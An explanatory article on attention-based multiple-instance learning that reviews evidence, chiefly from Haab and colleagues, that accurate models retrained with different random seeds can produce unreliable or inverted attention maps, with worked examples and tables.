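# Why accurate models can have unreliable attention, and how to measure it across random seeds

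## Attention weights, random seeds and model selection

An attention mechanism is a part of a neural network that sets how much each piece of an input counts towards the output. It gives each piece a non-negative number, called an attention weight. The weights sum to 1, and the network uses them to compute a weighted average of the pieces. Because the network already computes these weights for every prediction, people often read them as an explanation. A pathologist who sees most of the weight on one corner of a tissue image will tend to conclude that this corner determined the model's diagnosis.

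Because training involves chance, two copies of a model trained with identical settings can reach the same accuracy with very different attention. In *Is Attention Interpretation?*, Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022) tested this on artificial data in which they knew which pieces were important. Attention usually picked out those pieces, but in some highly accurate models it did not, and these models could not be identified from their accuracy. Researchers in language processing had been arguing since 2019 over whether attention explains anything. Haab and colleagues studied the question in multiple-instance learning, a simpler setting where the answer can be checked.

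### Bags and instances

In multiple-instance learning (MIL), each training example is a bag, which is an unordered set of items called instances, with one label for the whole set. In the standard case each instance also has its own label, 0 or 1, but the model is trained only on the bag labels. A bag is positive if at least one of its instances is positive, so its label is Y = max(y₁, …, y_K). An instance that determines the bag's label is called a key instance. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) uses a toy version built from images of handwritten digits, in which a bag is positive if it contains a 9.

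Pathology slides fit this scheme because of their size. A scanned slide can have billions of pixels, too many for an ordinary image network, so software cuts the tissue into small patches. Lu, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *Data Efficient and Weakly Supervised Computational Pathology on Whole Slide Images*, used patches 256 pixels wide and got an average of 820 from a lung biopsy and 24,714 from a surgically removed piece of lung. The diagnosis applies to the whole slide. The tumour may fill only a tiny part of the tissue, and marking it patch by patch would take pathologists far too long. The slide is therefore the bag, and the patches are the instances. Castro-Macías, Morales-Álvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Sm*, treat CT scans of the head the same way, with the scan as the bag and its slices as the instances.

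Single-cell biology measures a sample one cell at a time, so its data form bags almost by definition. *Annotation-free phenotype prediction using knowledge-augmented clustering from single-cell RNA sequencing data* points out that a patient's sample is an unordered collection of cells. A tumour sample mixes healthy and cancerous cells, and often only the patient has a label. Some applications use bags without the "at least one positive" rule. For example, *Explainable AI identifies diagnostic cells of genetic AML subtypes* describes a model that uses images of patients' cells to sort the patients into four genetic subtypes of acute myeloid leukaemia and a control group.

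### Attention pooling

A MIL model has to turn a bag of any size into one list of numbers of fixed length, a step called pooling. Taking the mean counts every instance equally; taking the maximum keeps only the largest value of each feature. Both rules are fixed before training starts. Ilse and colleagues replaced them with a weighted average whose weights the network learns. In the notation of Haab and colleagues, the calculation runs as follows:

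1. A network φ turns each instance xₖ into a list of features, φ(xₖ).
2. A small second network gives the instance a score, sₖ = w·tanh(Vφ(xₖ)). Training sets the matrix V and the vector w, and the function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1.
3. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, aₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), where the sum runs over the whole bag.
4. The weighted average Z = Σₖ aₖφ(xₖ) stands for the bag.
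5. A classifier ρ turns Z into a prediction, ρ(Z).

Suppose a bag has four patches with two features each, and only patch A contains tumour. Let V = (1, −1) and w = 2.

| Patch | φ(x) | tanh(Vφ(x)) | Score s | exp(s) | Weight a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 0.96 | 1.93 | 6.88 | 0.65 |
| B | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| C | (0, 1) | −0.76 | −1.52 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| D | (0.5, 0) | 0.46 | 0.92 | 2.52 | 0.24 |

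The weighted average is Z = (1.51, 0.11). Suppose the classifier uses only the first number, Z₁, and computes the probability of tumour as 1 / (1 + exp(1 − 2Z₁)). This gives 0.88, so the model classifies the slide as positive. The right patch also has the largest weight.

If every patch instead has a weight of 0.25, attention is uniform and the model takes an ordinary average. Z₁ falls to 0.875 and the probability to 0.68. The slide is still classified as positive, but patch A no longer has a higher weight than the others. Training compares only the final prediction with the bag's label, so in a case like this it does little to favor the first set of weights over the second.

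The weights are also relative to the other instances in the same bag. Adding a second patch identical to A would cut A's weight from 0.65 to 0.39, though A would contain just as much tumour. The same weight can therefore mean different things in different bags.

### Attention maps as evidence

Software usually rescales the weights, then overlays each patch of tissue with a colour that represents its weight. Ilse and colleagues subtracted the smallest weight in the image and divided by the range, so the patch with the highest weight always gets 1 and the patch with the lowest gets 0. Lu and colleagues converted the scores to percentiles. Either method can make weak attention look strong. For example, weights of 0.251, 0.250, 0.250 and 0.249 are nearly uniform, but Ilse and colleagues' method changes them to 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which span the whole colour scale.

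People in these fields have practical reasons to want such maps. Ilse and colleagues argued that a doctor should receive the relevant regions together with the diagnosis, and cited the right to an explanation in European data-protection law. Lu and colleagues proposed using the maps to check that a model relies on tissue features that pathologists already recognise, and to look for unknown biomarkers in the regions with high attention. But they warned that the scores are relative and not to expect a pixel-perfect outline of the tumour. Single-cell researchers hope for similar discoveries. *scMILD*, for example, presents a MIL method that classifies samples and looks for groups of cells associated with a condition.

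The practice has since become routine. *ASMIL* (Ye, Hamidi and colleagues, 2026) calls attention-based MIL the de facto choice for classifying slides into subtypes, partly because its attention maps serve as clinical evidence. *CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) notes that medical users often justify automated decisions with attention maps, but adds that the maps may highlight irrelevant regions.

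Researchers have mostly judged attention maps by looking at them. Castro-Macías and colleagues observed that researchers always measure classification with numbers, but that most of the work they reviewed checked location by comparing attention maps visually. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) goes further by having pathologists review its heatmaps, and describes their review as qualitative evidence. A convincing map is evidence about one trained model, but only weak evidence about the next model that the same code will produce.

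### Configurations, seeds and runs

A configuration is one choice of hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate (how large a step each update takes), the layer sizes and the depth. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training. A run is one training of one configuration with one seed.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list what varies from run to run. A seed can control:

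- the initial values of the network's weights;
- the order in which training examples arrive;
- random alterations to the examples, such as flipping an image;
- random operations inside the network, such as dropout, which switches off some units at each step.

Graphics processors add small rounding differences that no seed controls. Users can switch them off, but doing so reduced speed by about 15% in the library that Summers and Dinneen tested.

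These researchers trained a small image classifier 100 times for each source of randomness, holding the other sources fixed. Every source had about the same effect. Accuracy stayed close to 90%, with a standard deviation of roughly a quarter of a percentage point, yet any two models disagreed on more than 10% of the test images. Even changing one initial weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent produced nearly as much variation as all the other sources combined.

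Rounding may matter less elsewhere. *The FID Lottery* (2026) retrained an image generator 24 times with the same seed, and attributes the spread between its ordinary runs to the intended random draws rather than to rounding. So whether a fixed seed makes a run repeatable depends on the model and the hardware.

In pathology, the seed can also change accuracy itself. In *Reducing Variability of Multiple Instance Learning Methods for Digital Pathology*, Mammadov, Le Folgoc and colleagues (2025) trained the attention model of Ilse and colleagues with ten initialisation seeds to detect breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. They measured AUC but not attention. AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive slide gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, ranged from 76.4% to 90.7% across the seeds.

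### The usual selection routine

With so many possible configurations and seeds, researchers need a way to settle on one model. Haab and colleagues reproduced the common routine, and their simplest dataset, made of four-number vectors, shows its scale:

1. List the configurations to try. Their grid of learning rates, training lengths, layer sizes and depths had 1,296 combinations.
2. Train each configuration with a few seeds. They used five, which for the full grid makes 6,480 runs.
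3. Measure each model's accuracy on a validation set, a group of bags kept out of training, and rank the models.
4. Keep the winner and measure its accuracy once more on a separate test set.
5. In an application, compute the winner's attention map and present it as the explanation.

Studies select models in different ways. Ilse and colleagues chose the hyperparameters with the highest validation performance. Lu and colleagues fixed most settings in advance and saved the version of the model with the lowest validation loss, a measure of prediction error. Others also select the seed. One of the methods that Mammadov and colleagues compared trains ten models with different data orders and keeps the one with the best validation score. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) counts this as a safe use of seeds, on the grounds that a seed is a hyperparameter like any other. That is reasonable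 when the goal is accuracy, because the validation set measures it.

Attention first appears in step 5, after the model has been chosen. In most applications it could not be checked earlier, because checking whether attention falls on the key instances requires instance labels, and people use MIL because they lack those labels. If several runs tie on validation accuracy but differ in attention, the routine chooses among them without considering attention, so the map the pathologist sees depends partly on chance.

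### Two questions about an explanation

An attention map can be right in two senses. It can highlight what matters in the data, such as the tumour, and it can reflect what the model computes, which is called faithfulness.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) showed, for a different kind of explanation, that the better method depends on the user's question. The paper compared two ways of dividing credit for a prediction among its input features. The first gives credit only to features that the model uses, while the second shares credit with features correlated with them. The first is better for an applicant who has been refused a loan and needs to know about the bank's model. In a simulation on real loan data, changing the features it ranked highest lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than changing those the second method ranked highest.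 The second is better for a biologist who wants to find the genes behind a drug response and cares little about any particular model. In a simulation where the response depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, it recovered more of the 40 than the first method did.

Attention maps can fail either test separately. If a model has learned to detect cancer from a stain that happens to be common on cancer slides, a faithful map will highlight the stain and miss the tumour. Conversely, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, warns that a heatmap may overlap a lesion because of the image's structure or preparation, even though the model used other evidence. Such a map would look right to a radiologist. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) uses "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation is to people, and argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation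 may be the worst case.

The weights in attention pooling enter the calculation directly, but this doesn't settle whether they are faithful, because an instance's contribution also depends on its feature value. In the worked example, patch D has about two and a half times the weight of patch B but half the feature value, so it adds 0.12 to the number that the classifier uses, compared with 0.09 for patch B. Patch C would add nothing to that number at any weight.

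Haab and colleagues' main measure, the instance AUC (IAUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen key instance gets more attention than a randomly chosen unimportant one. It compares attention with the true instance labels, so it measures how well attention finds the key instances in the data. A low IAUC shows that attention missed them, but not whether the model ignored them or used them in a way that the weights don't reflect.

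## Retraining accuracy-selected models one hundred times

To find out how often accurate models have misleading attention, Haab and colleagues chose configurations by validation accuracy alone and trained each one 100 more times with new seeds. They had built the data themselves, so they could compute the IAUC of every run.

The study has two versions, one from July 2022 and one presented later that year at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The versions use different data and search different configurations, so their figures are not interchangeable. The workshop version has less noise in its simplest data and a smaller search.

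### Nine tasks with known key instances

In the workshop version, the researchers combined three kinds of data with three rules for labelling a bag. Each kind of data has up to three populations of instances:

| Data | One instance | Population 0 | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Four random numbers | Centred on (0, 0, 0, 0) | Centred on (1, 1, 1, 1) | Centred on (−1, 1, 1, 1) |
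| MNIST | Image of a handwritten digit | All other digits | The digit 3 | The digit 9 |
| CyTOF | 27 protein measurements from one breast-tumour cell | Luminal cells | Basal cells, cluster B2 | Basal cells, cluster B1 |

The three rules are:

- MIL, the standard case: a bag is positive if it contains population 1. These tasks have no population 2, so in the MNIST version a 9 is just another unimportant digit.
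- AND: a bag is positive if it contains both population 1 and population 2.
- XOR: a bag is positive if it contains population 1 or population 2, but not both.

The AND rule imitates a tumour in which two communities of cells help each other grow, so patients with both do worse. The XOR rule imitates a tumour in which two communities weaken each other, for example by making the tumour respond better to a drug when both are present.

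The Gaussian numbers have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the centres of any two populations are 2 apart, so the populations overlap very little. In the MIL task, a method given both exact distributions could reach an IAUC of about 0.998, so the overlap can explain very little of a low score.

The CyTOF data come from real cells that another group had measured by mass cytometry, which records many proteins in one cell at a time, and had sorted into clusters. Cluster B2 is strongly associated with triple-negative breast cancer. But the bags are artificial, because the researchers filled them with randomly chosen cells instead of using each patient's own sample.

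Each task has 1,000 bags of 250 instances. The researchers kept the datasets small to resemble biomedical datasets. In the MIL tasks, an instance has an equal chance of belonging to population 0 or 1. In the AND and XOR tasks, the proportions are 40% for population 0 and 30% for each of the other two.

These proportions can't describe every bag, because nearly every MIL bag would then contain a key instance and be positive, and nearly every XOR bag would contain both key populations and be negative. The researchers must have built some of the bags differently, but don't explain how.

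### From a grid search to 4,500 runs

The search followed the usual selection routine, with five seeds per configuration. For the Gaussian data, the grid covered five hidden-layer sizes, six attention-layer sizes, three depths for the network φ and three for the classifier ρ. This gives 5 × 6 × 3 × 3 = 270 configurations, or 1,350 runs per task. The CyTOF grid was the same size, and the MNIST grid had 4 × 6 × 2 × 2 = 96 configurations, or 480 runs per task.

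The researchers kept the top five configurations for each of the nine tasks and trained each configuration 100 times with different seeds, for a total of 4,500 runs. They computed each run's IAUC on the positive bags in the test set.

In the July version, the researchers also varied the learning rate and the length of training, which gave the larger grid of 1,296 Gaussian configurations (4 learning rates × 3 training lengths × 3 hidden-layer sizes × 4 attention-layer sizes × 3 × 3 depths). For the workshop version, they fixed the learning rate at 0.005 and trained every model for 500 passes through the data.

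Each retraining run represents a case where someone adopts the most accurate settings and trains a model with an arbitrary seed. The 100 runs show the range of attention maps that this person might get.

### About half of the selected configurations were unreliable

Two of the top configurations for the Gaussian MIL task, both selected for validation accuracy, differ in how much their explanations depend on the seed. In one, the IAUC of the runs clusters tightly around 0.95, so nearly any seed gives a good explanation. In the other, most runs also do well, but a noticeable minority have an IAUC of about 0.4, slightly worse than random.

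Haab and colleagues called a configuration "bad", or unreliable, if at least 10% of its runs had an IAUC below 0.65. The table below shows their workshop results, with the last three columns concerning the relationship between accuracy and attention.

| Task | Mean IAUC | Unreliable configurations | Correlation of accuracy with IAUC | Largest IAUC spread | Smallest IAUC spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
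| Gaussian MIL | 0.84 | 2 of 5 | 0.04 ± 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Gaussian AND | 0.70 | 5 of 5 | 0.53 ± 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Gaussian XOR | 0.86 | 4 of 5 | 0.62 ± 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| MNIST MIL | 0.91 | 0 of 5 | −0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| MNIST AND | 0.69 | 5 of 5 | 0.12 ± 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| MNIST XOR | 0.91 | 1 of 5 | 0.21 ± 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| CyTOF MIL | about 0.86 | 0 of 5 | 0.14 ± 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
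| CyTOF AND | 0.76 | 3 of 5 | 0.17 ± 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| CyTOF XOR | 0.84 | 2 of 5 | 0.23 ± 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.24 |

The paper's summary table appears to misprint the CyTOF MIL row, so the mean here is an estimate from the supplement's binned results, and the count comes from its histograms. For Gaussian MIL, the summary table lists two unreliable configurations, but the histograms mark three.

On the lower count, 22 of the 45 configurations were unreliable. A configuration counts as unreliable even if nine in ten of its runs are good, so this does not mean that half of the runs failed. Of the 4,500 runs, 3,021 had a validation accuracy above 90%. Among these accurate runs, 64% had an IAUC above 0.9, another 16% were between 0.8 and 0.9, and about 8% were below 0.6.

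So a person who trained one of these models and saw high accuracy would probably get a good map, but would have roughly a one in twelve chance of getting one close to random or worse. The researchers warned that an unlucky scientist could base new hypotheses on a nonsensical explanation.

The pattern of failures also differed between the tasks. In the Gaussian MIL task, 78% of the accurate runs had an IAUC above 0.8, while 12% failed badly, with an IAUC below 0.6, and few fell in between. In the MNIST AND task, about two-thirds of all runs fell between 0.6 and 0.7, so mediocre attention was the normal result. Retraining with another seed would therefore probably improve a poor map in the Gaussian MIL task, but would usually bring little improvement in the MNIST AND task.

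The AND tasks had the lowest mean IAUC for each kind of data. The MIL rule was the easiest for MNIST, where no configuration was unreliable.

### Accuracy gave little warning

If runs with poor attention also had slightly lower accuracy, researchers could discard them during validation. Haab and colleagues tested for this link with Spearman's correlation, which compares the ranking of runs by accuracy with their ranking by IAUC. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they have no overall tendency to agree or disagree, and −1 if they are exactly opposite.

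In the MIL tasks the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.14, so accuracy was nearly useless as a guide, partly because most runs hardly differed in accuracy. All 500 MNIST MIL runs were above 90%, as were 491 of the 500 Gaussian MIL runs. The other nine Gaussian runs were below 60%, so they had barely learned the task. Accuracy is enough to rule out those nine, but it does little to rank the remaining 491.

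The Gaussian AND and XOR tasks had much higher correlations, 0.53 and 0.62, so filtering models by accuracy would help here. In the AND task, 66% of the runs with an accuracy above 90% had an IAUC above 0.9, compared with only 11% of the runs with an accuracy of 80–90%. But about a quarter of the runs with an accuracy above 90% still had an IAUC below 0.6.

Conversely, some models had a high IAUC despite their low accuracy. In the MNIST XOR task, 167 runs had an accuracy of only 70–80%, and 81% of them had an IAUC above 0.9, compared with 85% of the runs with an accuracy above 90%. Many of these less accurate models had therefore learned to find the 3s and 9s without fully learning the rule that connects them to the bag's label.

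### Inverted attention in accurate runs

For each configuration, the researchers also took the 10% of runs with the highest validation accuracy, usually about ten runs, and subtracted the lowest IAUC among them from the highest. This difference, listed in the table as the spread, shows how much attention can differ between models that nobody would reject for low accuracy.

The largest spread was 0.77, in the Gaussian XOR task. Since an IAUC can't exceed 1, the worst of those runs must have had an IAUC of 0.23 or lower. Its attention was inverted, meaning that an unimportant instance usually got more weight than a key instance. In the Gaussian AND task, about 5% of the 328 runs with accuracy above 90% had an IAUC below 0.1.

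Inverted attention is worse than random attention for someone reading a map. Random maps have no consistent pattern, so two of them would differ, which might make the reader suspicious. An inverted map consistently highlights one kind of instance, which a biologist could easily mistake for the cause of the disease.

In the Gaussian MIL task, the spread among the most accurate runs was 0.56 for one configuration and 0.04 for another, though both ranked in the top five by validation accuracy. Some configurations are therefore much more dependable than others, but you can't tell which from their accuracy.

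The spread is a crude measure because it depends on just two runs, so a single bad one can make it large. There is also no unique top tenth if most of the 100 runs have the same accuracy, and the researchers do not describe how they broke ties.

### What good and failed maps looked like

Haab and colleagues plotted the Gaussian MIL instances in two dimensions and coloured each by its attention. In the good model, attention was almost constant over the unimportant instances. Over the key instances, it rose steeply with distance from the boundary between the two populations. Even in a good map, then, borderline key instances got less weight than those that clearly belonged to population 1.

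In the failed model, attention was almost uniform over much of the data. A small minority of instances received more attention, but less than the peaks in the good model. Haab and colleagues added in the July version that these were not necessarily key instances.

A nearly uniform map should be easy to recognise from the raw weights, but the usual rescaling hides the uniformity in the finished map. With 250 instances, uniform attention gives each one a weight of 0.004, so a user could check how far the raw weights depart from that. This check would miss inverted attention, in which the weights may differ greatly.

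### The size of the attention layer made little difference

The researchers had expected the size of the attention network's hidden layer to matter most for the quality of explanations. This size is the number of rows in the matrix V, and it sets how many features of an instance the attention network can combine into a score. They tried ten sizes from 1 to 50 on the Gaussian and MNIST MIL tasks and kept the rest of the network fixed.

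The IAUC changed only slightly with layer size, and no size had a clear advantage. For the Gaussian task, the best size was 1. With a single row, the score can vary along only one direction in the feature space, which is enough to separate two populations. In the MNIST task, larger layers improved neither IAUC nor accuracy.

This counts against the idea that attention failed because the layer was too small. But the researchers ran the test only on MIL tasks, while most of the unreliable configurations were in the AND and XOR tasks. A layer that can pick out one key population might still be too small to pick out two.

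### Findings that held in both versions

The July version used the same nine tasks, but its Gaussian numbers had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.5. The populations therefore overlapped more. For the MIL task, this lowers the best possible IAUC from about 0.998 to about 0.92. Haab and colleagues obtained these results in July:

| Task | Mean IAUC | Unreliable configurations | Correlation of accuracy with IAUC | Largest IAUC spread |
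|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian MIL | 0.75 | 1 of 5 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Gaussian AND | 0.59 | 5 of 5 | 0.50 ± 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Gaussian XOR | 0.72 | 5 of 5 | 0.65 ± 0.16 | 0.28 |
| MNIST MIL | 0.80 | 0 of 5 | −0.03 ± 0.06 | 0.41 |
| MNIST AND | 0.69 | 2 of 5 | −0.01 ± 0.12 | 0.42 |
| MNIST XOR | 0.84 | 2 of 5 | 0.12 ± 0.24 | 0.83 |
| CyTOF MIL | 0.76 | 1 of 5 | 0 | 0.62 |
| CyTOF AND | 0.75 | 3 of 5 | 0.07 ± 0.12 | 0.81 |
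| CyTOF XOR | 0.77 | 3 of 5 | 0.04 ± 0.06 | 0.63 |

The researchers entered the two correlations of exactly 0 by convention. Every run in those tasks had 100% accuracy, so accuracy could not provide any information about attention.

The main finding held when the data and grid changed. In both versions, 22 of the 45 selected configurations were unreliable, if the workshop version's Gaussian MIL count is taken from the summary table. Accuracy was almost uninformative about attention in the MIL tasks and moderately informative only in the Gaussian AND and XOR tasks. In both versions, all five Gaussian AND configurations were unreliable and none of the MNIST MIL configurations was.

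Inverted attention also appeared in both. The July spread of 0.83 for MNIST XOR means that two of the most accurate runs of the same configuration differed by 0.83 in IAUC, so the lower one scored 0.17 or less. A researcher could not have identified the better run by comparing their accuracy.

Results for individual tasks were much less stable. The largest spread for MNIST XOR was only 0.16 in the workshop version, although it used the same rule and digits. The researchers had searched a different grid and so retrained different configurations. The study is therefore good evidence that accurate models can fail in this way, but weak evidence about which tasks are most at risk.

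### Limits of the experiment

The bags are artificial, and about half of the instances in a positive MIL bag are key, whereas a tumour may occupy a tiny part of a slide. With so many key instances, an ordinary average is enough to tell positive Gaussian bags from negative ones, so a model can do well without useful attention. Haab and colleagues write that their results held for other proportions and bag sizes, except in extreme cases such as very rare populations or very small bags. Slides with small tumours may be such a case.

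The networks were also very small, with hidden layers of 2 to 10 units for the Gaussian and CyTOF data and 8 to 64 for the digits. Pathology models usually take their features from a large network pretrained on tissue images, so the failure rates in these experiments can't be carried over to those models.

The number of unreliable configurations depends on the two thresholds, which the researchers did not derive from any application. For example, MNIST AND had a mean IAUC of 0.69 in both versions, but it had two unreliable configurations in the July version and five in the workshop version. Most of its runs in the workshop version were between 0.6 and 0.7, so a small shift in the threshold of 0.65 could reclassify many of them. The July threshold was also strict for the noisier Gaussian data, where even a stable configuration had an IAUC of only about 0.75.

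The importance labels for AND and XOR are also a convention, because these rules have no standard definition of a key instance. The researchers decided to count both population 1 and population 2. Suppose a model gives high attention to every member of population 1 and treats population 2 like the unimportant instances. In a positive AND bag, half of the key instances would rank above the unimportant ones and the other half would tie with them, giving an IAUC of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the model ranked population 2 below the unimportant instances, its IAUC would be 0.5, and the run would count as failed even though it had found one of the two populations perfectly.

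This may explain part of the low scores in the AND tasks. It doesn't affect the MIL tasks, where key instances are clearly defined and accurate runs still failed. The MIL tasks are therefore the study's strongest evidence.

### Later evidence

No direct replication appears to have been published by December 2026. The closest parallel is an experiment in *xMIL* (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, 2024), which also used bags of handwritten digits. In one task, the label depended on whether the bag contained an 8, a 9, both or neither. Hense and colleagues repeated each experiment 30 times and scored the explanations on whether they ranked instances supporting a label at the top and instances counting against it at the bottom.

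The models classified the test bags with an AUC of 1.00, but their attention again explained the predictions poorly. It scored 0.53, compared with 0.31 for a random ordering and 0.91 for the best method, which traces the prediction back through the network to each instance. The seed made almost no difference to the attention score, whose standard deviation over the 30 repetitions rounded to 0.00.

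The measure accounts for part of the low score, because attention weights are never negative and so can't show that an instance is evidence against a label, whatever the seed. None of the 30 runs failed in the way that Haab and colleagues observed. If a tenth of runs failed that way, the chance of seeing no failure in 30 would be about 4%. Attention evidently does not vary between seeds in every setup, so users have to measure the variation for their own model.

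*A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of Multiple Instance Learning for 3D Neuroimage Classification* (2026) tested attention on real medical data, though without retraining one configuration many times. It used a large set of head scans in which every slice was labeled for bleeding. Attention found the relevant slices no better than a fixed bell-shaped curve that ignores the image and always gives the most weight to the middle of the scan. This is a reason to compare IAUC on real data with a simple baseline as well as with 0.5, because key instances may be in predictable places.

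In *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) tested the faithfulness of heatmaps in ten pathology datasets by removing patches in the order given by each heatmap and recording how the model's prediction changed. In almost all cases, attention heatmaps did not reflect how the model had reached its prediction. IAUC measures something different from faithfulness, and the study compared explanation methods rather than seeds. Still, the results suggest that attention can be a poor explanation in large pathology models as well as in small networks trained on artificial bags.

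*Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (2026) proposes a statistical test to address the same weakness. Training optimises attention only for the bag's label, so a high weight is not statistical evidence that an instance differs from normal ones. The test checks whether the highlighted instances differ significantly from a reference instance, correcting for the fact that attention selected them. It could detect when a map highlights ordinary tissue, but it would not find key instances that the map missed.

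## Why accurate models can put attention in the wrong place

When a model can get the bag labels right with uniform or even inverted attention, training has little reason to correct it.

### An ordinary average can be enough

The Gaussian MIL task in the July version of the study by Haab and colleagues is simple enough to check by hand. The researchers did not publish the following calculation, but it uses their settings. Unimportant instances are centred on (0, 0, 0, 0) and key instances on (1, 1, 1, 1). Only an instance's position along the line between these centres helps to show whether it is key. This position is t = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) / 2, which has a mean of 0 for unimportant instances and 2 for key instances, with a standard deviation of 1 for both.

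Suppose attention is uniform, so the model simply averages t over the 250 instances:

- In a negative bag, the average has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √(1/250) ≈ 0.063.
- In a positive bag, each instance has an even chance of being key, so the average has a mean of 1. The variance of a single instance is now 2, because the random mix of populations adds 1 to the noise. The average has a standard deviation of √(2/250) ≈ 0.089.

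A threshold at 0.41 is about 6.5 standard deviations from both means and would misclassify about 3 bags in 100 billion. Accuracy is effectively perfect, but the IAUC is 0.5 because every instance has the same weight.

The best possible attention would rank instances by t. The difference in t between a random key instance and a random unimportant one has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The best IAUC is therefore Φ(2/√2) = Φ(√2) ≈ 0.92, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Replacing useless attention with the best possible attention would raise the IAUC from 0.5 to 0.92 without changing accuracy.

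A model with inverted attention can also classify bags accurately. Suppose the attention score is −t/2, so a typical unimportant instance gets about 2.7 times the weight of a typical key instance. This reverses the best ranking and gives an IAUC of 0.08. The weighted average of t is about −0.50 in negative bags and 0.04 in positive bags, with standard deviations of 0.080 and 0.113. A threshold between the two averages misclassifies about 0.3% of bags. Key instances make up half of a positive bag, so they shift the average noticeably even with low weights.

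Uniform attention becomes less accurate when key instances are rare. If a fraction p of the instances in a positive bag are key, the average of t has a mean of 2p and a standard deviation of √((1 + 4p(1 − p)) / 250). The threshold in the table is the same number of standard deviations from the positive and negative means.

| Key instances in a positive bag | Mean of the average | Standard deviation | Distance to threshold | Bags misclassified |
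|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.089 | 6.5 SD | almost none |
| 20% | 0.4 | 0.081 | 2.8 SD | 0.3% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.074 | 1.5 SD | 7% |
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.8 SD | 22% |

At 20%, a model can still be almost perfectly accurate without using attention. At 10%, better attention starts to improve accuracy, and at 5% it can improve accuracy a lot.

These errors apply to averages of t itself, but a real model averages learned features, which could lower the error. For example, the network φ could learn a feature that is 1 if t is above 2 and 0 otherwise. With 5% key instances, a positive bag would have about 11.7 instances above 2 on average, compared with 5.7 in a negative bag. Counting these instances would cut the error from 22% to about 15%, even with uniform attention.

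An even better feature is log(1 − p + p·exp(2t − 2)). Because the instances in these bags are independent, the most accurate possible classifier takes the unweighted average of this feature over the bag and compares it with a threshold. A φ flexible enough to compute this feature would make attention unnecessary, however rare the key instances were, but the small networks in the study may only have approximated it.

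*High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (Barnfield, Cui and Lu, 2025) gives a general formula for the error of models that average raw inputs. The error depends on θR/√L, where θ is the distance between key and unimportant instances, R is the number of key instances and L is the bag size. When half the bags are positive, the error in very large bags is Φ(−θR / (2√L)). For the 5% case above (θ = 2, R = 12.5, L = 250), this gives 21%, close to the 22% in the table.

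The formula also suggests that averaging would work poorly on pathology slides. If a bag has 25,000 instances and still only 12.5 key ones, the error rises to 47%, barely better than guessing. The signal θ would have to be ten times as strong to bring the error back to 21%. Attention can do much better. Barnfield and colleagues prove that with the best parameters, its error vanishes in very large bags once θ exceeds √(2 ln L). This threshold rises only from 3.3 to 4.5 as the bag grows from 250 to 25,000 instances. Models should therefore gain more from learning attention on large slides with small tumours than on Haab and colleagues' bags, unless the learned features make averaging good enough.

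### Three accurate models with the wrong focus

*On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2022) shows that the problem extends beyond uniform attention. It introduces a task called selective dependence classification. Each input is a "mosaic" of m segments, exactly one of which is the foreground segment. This segment belongs to one of k classes, and that class is the mosaic's label. The other segments are background, drawn independently of the label. The training data contain the label but not the position of the foreground segment.

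In MIL terms, a mosaic is a bag and the foreground segment is its only key instance. A MIL model must decide whether a bag contains a key instance, but every mosaic contains one, so the model here must decide which class that instance belongs to.

Their focus-classify attention model uses attention pooling. A focus network scores the segments, and a classification network predicts the class from their weighted average. Unlike the MIL models above, the basic version averages the raw segments rather than learned features.

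Pandey and colleagues measure attention with FT ("focus true"), the share of mosaics in which the foreground segment scores higher than every background segment. With nine segments, guessing would give an FT of 11%. FT is stricter than IAUC, which compares the key instance with one unimportant instance at a time. With the overlapping Gaussian populations above and one key instance among nine, the best ranking would have an IAUC of 0.92 but an FT of only 69%.

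The researchers then built three small examples, each with 200 training mosaics of nine segments. Each segment was two numbers, so they could plot what the networks had learned. All three models reached 100% accuracy with an FT of about 70%, for different reasons.

In one case, the focus network treated one of the three foreground classes as background. It gave high scores to foreground segments of classes 1 and 3 but low scores to those of class 2. A mosaic of class 2 therefore produced an average made up mostly of background, and the classification network learned to label such an average as class 2. Similarly, a model could look for cars and planes and answer "bird" when it finds neither. Its answers may all be right, but its attention map for a bird will highlight something irrelevant. Two simple linear networks could have solved the mosaic task with perfect focus, but training did not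 find them.

In another case, the focus network was too simple to reach an FT of 100%, even with more training or a different seed. Both the focus and classification networks were linear, and no straight line could separate foreground from background segments. The classification network still learned to compensate for the focus network's mistakes.

In the last example, the classification network was flexible enough to distinguish the six classes using only a plain average of the nine segments, so it succeeded before the focus network had learned much. For three of the classes, the focus network gave more weight to background than to foreground, even though a very simple rule would have given perfect focus. This example is the closest parallel to the Gaussian MIL task, where a plain average is also enough for classification.

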